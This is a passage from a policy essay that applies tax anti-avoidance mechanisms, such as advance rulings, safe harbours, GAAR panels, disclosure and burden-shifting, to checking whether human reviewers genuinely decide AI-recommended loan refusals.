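The regulator also considered something closer to a rule, which would have described the stages of automation in detail and specified which include meaningful human involvement. It expected this option to give the public the most confidence but rejected it, partly because it would take too long and small firms might struggle with it. Kaplow's analysis suggests a drawback to that choice, since tens of thousands of firms now have to interpret the standard themselves. But an evasive employer could have used a published list of stages to learn exactly what to imitate.

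### Advance rulings

A taxpayer who obtains an advance ruling learns how the tax authority will treat a transaction before carrying it out. When Britain was considering its GAAR, *The future of tax avoidance*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, doubted that the rule could be certain enough without such a procedure, especially for planning that was neither ordinary nor outrageous. American taxpayers cannot get a ruling on economic substance. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced in 2010 that it would not rule on whether the doctrine was relevant to a transaction or whether the transaction satisfied it, and it declined to publish a list of safe transactions. Companies therefore risk a strict penalty without being able to find out in advance how the IRS will apply the doctrine to them.

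Where rulings exist, they help the taxpayers who can wait for them. In an advance pricing agreement, a company and the tax authority agree on the prices that members of the company's group may charge each other. According to EY (2026), the IRS received 3,633 applications for these agreements between 1991 and 2025 and concluded 2,676, an average of about 76 a year. The Australian Taxation Office's *Public and multinational business advice and guidance program* reports that advisers made more than 85% of the requests to its programme for large businesses, 44% of them from the four biggest accounting firms. It adds that some cases take a long time, and that slow answers from taxpayers are one of the main reasons.

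A lender could apply for a ruling by describing its process: how many files each officer handles, what appears on the screen, and who may reverse a refusal. The regulator could review results from a trial of the process before ruling. At 76 rulings a year, it would need almost 580 years to cover the 44,000 British businesses, so it would do better to focus on the largest lenders and on software that many lenders use. A ruling on the software alone would not be enough, because the employers the regulator interviewed had often used genuine decision-support tools to reject candidates automatically.

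Rulings on lending would also go out of date faster than rulings on tax. A tax ruling on the sale of a subsidiary covers one transaction on stated terms, whereas a lender may update its model in March and raise its officers' targets in June. A ruling on lending should therefore apply to one version of the process and end when the lender changes it significantly. It should also end if the officers start missing errors they used to catch, since a review can get worse without anyone changing its design.

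### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions, without making it unlawful to fall outside them. Under OECD guidelines, for example, a group that provides routine services such as payroll to its subsidiaries may charge its costs plus 5%. It does not have to prove that an independent firm would have charged the same.

For lenders, the conditions might be that no officer handles more than 48 files a day (ten minutes each in an eight-hour day), that the officer reads the application before seeing the recommendation, and that reversing a refusal takes no more work than confirming it. A small lender could check these without a lawyer. But an officer could spend the ten minutes looking at a phone, and a lender that used to allow 20 minutes per file might cut the time to ten once it knew that was enough to meet the condition.

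The regulator could reduce the first problem by adding a condition about results, such as requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors. It could also deny the protection to a lender whose managers knew that the reviews were empty. That would follow Weisbach's suggestion to back up a simple rule for ordinary cases with a standard. The second problem has no neat solution, because some lenders that previously did better than any published threshold will drop to it.

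### Panels

HMRC must ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion before it uses the GAAR against a taxpayer. Three panel members consider whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, and a court that later hears the case must take their opinion into account. The panel can also give a single opinion on a scheme that many people have used.

Critics attacked the panel from both sides before it had issued any opinions. Business representatives objected that HMRC could proceed even if the panel disagreed, according to International Tax Review's *What you need to know about the UK GAAR consultation*. The government answered that deciding the law was a matter for the courts. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that HMRC would hardly ever proceed if even one member thought the taxpayer's conduct reasonable,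 so every member would in effect have a veto.

The panel's recent opinions do not suggest that its members protect their profession's schemes. In January, the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) found it unreasonable to avoid inheritance tax by buying shares in a company and giving them to an employee trust. In July, it took the same view of a scheme for disguising pay. However, HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has reason not to refer weak ones, so the opinions cannot show how many abusive schemes it left alone because it feared a dissenting member.

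Australia has a similar body. The ATO's *General Anti-Avoidance Rules Panel* (2025) describes a panel that includes business and professional people and advises the officials who decide whether to apply the country's GAAR.

A panel on AI decisions could judge whether a type of review was reasonable, and its published opinions would guide lenders that use the same software. Its members should include people who have been refused loans, or at least their advisers, since a panel of bankers might regard 72 seconds as normal. The panel would also need better evidence than its British counterpart gets. The GAAR Advisory Panel's *GAAR procedures for dealing with referred cases* explains that the British panel holds no hearings, relies on written submissions and has no budget, and that in some referrals it cannot ask either side for more information. Written submissions may be enough for tax schemes,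 which consist largely of documents. But a lender's written policy may describe a careful review that never takes place, so a panel on AI decisions would need logs and test results.

### Senior approval

Another safeguard requires an examiner to get permission from someone more senior before using the doctrine. In 2011 the IRS told its examiners to work through a list of questions about a transaction and then get an executive's approval before asserting that the transaction lacked economic substance. It dropped the executive approval requirement in 2022. A separate statute still requires a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing.

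The best figures on this kind of filter come from Canada, where the tax authority refers possible GAAR cases to an internal committee. International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule* quotes government auditors who found that the committee applied the rule in 897 of 1,163 cases between 1988 and September 2013. It did not apply the rule in the other 266 cases (23%), which suggests that the committee's review was more than a formality.

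The later figures are less reassuring. According to the tax authority's analysis, the committee applied the rule in 77 of 80 cases of aggressive planning in 2012. The auditors could not confirm this because the authority had not documented a third of the committee's decisions in the period they examined. A committee that agrees with 96% of recommendations may be careful and well advised, or it may be approving whatever it receives. The rate alone is not enough to tell which, just as a low override rate is not enough to tell whether a loan officer is really deciding.

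Regulators of AI decisions could require senior approval for accusations and fines, which can do lasting harm to a lender that turns out to be innocent. Requiring it for ordinary inspections would be a mistake, because an inspector who needs an executive's signature to look at a log will look at fewer logs, and the Canadian committee handled only about 45 cases a year. Whoever approves an accusation or fine should also have to record their reasons.

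### Mandatory disclosure

Disclosure rules make promoters and users report a scheme before the tax authority knows whether it is abusive. In Britain, a promoter must describe a scheme to HMRC if it has certain features, such as an unusually high fee or a demand for confidentiality. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which customers quote on their tax returns. HMRC can then find all the scheme's users and ask Parliament to close the gap early. The American penalties serve a similar aim, because the rate for a doubtful transaction falls from 40% to 20% if the company has disclosed it.

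For lenders, the features that trigger disclosure could be a daily target above 100 files per officer, a screen that shows only the score, or a rule requiring written reasons only when the officer reverses a refusal. Software companies would have to report products with those features, and lenders would quote the product's number in an annual filing. Neither step would be an admission, and a lender could disclose a target of 150 files and explain that most of its applications are very simple.

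According to the ICO's assessment, British central government departments and their agencies must publish a description of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, and the register listed more than 100 systems in November 2025. Because the duty depends on influence, a department should not be able to escape it by calling a tool "decision support". But the entries do not typically report how many cases a tool handles, so a reader cannot tell whether it affects 50 people or five million. A register of lenders should require them to report their number of refusals and number of officers, which together show the time available for each file.

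### The burden of proof for 100,000 refusals

In most tax disputes the taxpayer has to show that the authority's assessment is wrong, but under the British GAAR, as Tax Research UK complained, HMRC has to prove that an arrangement is abusive. Germany divides the burden. An arrangement is abusive there if the taxpayer chose an inappropriate legal form that led to a tax advantage the law does not provide for. The taxpayer can rebut this with evidence of non-tax reasons that are significant given the arrangement as a whole.

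The German approach would suit the lender, because there are too many refusals to argue about each one. An inspector who spent ten minutes on each of a year's 100,000 refusals would need nearly 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years. An experienced officer could decide a random sample of 500 again in about two working weeks. If 40 of those refusals were wrong, the lender probably made between 5,600 and 10,400 wrong refusals that year.

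Such a sample measures mistakes but does not show who decided, so the inspector would also use planted errors and the lender's logs. From the logs, the inspector can learn that an officer confirmed 30 refusals in a minute, or never opened the payslips. If the evidence showed that humans were not really deciding in the process as a whole, the law could presume that the AI made every refusal in that period. The lender could rebut the presumption for a particular file, for instance with notes of a phone call in which the officer asked the applicant about a debt.

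The presumption should also have limits when a lender passes the tests. Passing shows that its officers usually decide, but an applicant may have evidence that nobody opened their file. That applicant should still be able to win, because Britain's draft guidance requires meaningful involvement in every decision. The regulator would judge the process by samples, and individual complaints would deal with exceptions.

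Lenders would have to keep the logs, and some would record everything because that is cheaper than deciding what matters. A law could limit this cost by requiring only a few items: when the officer opened and closed the file, which documents they viewed, what the model recommended, and any note the officer wrote. Inspectors should treat even these records with some suspicion, because software can open a payslip without the officer looking at it.

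### What should follow from failing the test

A tax authority applying a GAAR can disregard the scheme, and many modern rules let it tax a reconstructed transaction that reflects what really happened. In the lender's case, the equivalent is to treat the refusals as the AI's decisions. If the law bans such decisions, the lender has broken it. Under a law like Britain's, the lender owes each applicant the four safeguards for automated decisions.

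Neither result gives an applicant a proper decision unless the regulator can also order one. The most suitable orders and penalties depend on what the inspector finds:

| Finding | What applicants should get | What the lender should face |
|---|---|---|
| Officers had slipped into confirming everything, and managers did not know | A new decision by a person, or the safeguards if the law allows automation | The cost of putting things right |
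| Managers knew and carried on | The same, with compensation for provable losses | A fine larger than the money saved |
| The log records reviews that never happened | The same | A fine and possibly prosecution for false records |
| The lender relied on a ruling that still applied | A new decision if they ask for one | No fine |

The first row resembles strict liability, but only for the duty to repair the damage. An applicant who never had a human decision needs one whether or not the lender acted in good faith. A fine imposed regardless of fault would be harder to defend while the standard remains vague, because lenders that had made a reasonable guess at what it required would have to pay.

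Reopening decisions would not by itself deter a dishonest lender. At £20 an hour, spending ten minutes re-deciding each of 100,000 applications would cost about £333,000, not much more than the £320,000 the lender saved by not hiring eight officers. If regulators caught one such lender in four, the expected cost would be about £83,000, so the lender could still expect to profit from breaking the law. Removing that expected profit would take a fine of roughly £950,000 on top of the cost of the new decisions. A higher chance of detection would allow a smaller fine, which is another reason to require disclosure.

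A new decision is also less useful the later it comes. After two years, some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and others will have lost the house they wanted to buy. The regulator could require the lender to start with recent refusals and with the groups that had the most mistakes in the sample, such as self-employed people whose income the model had misread. It should also forbid the lender from showing the old recommendation to the officers who make the new decisions, because they may just repeat it.
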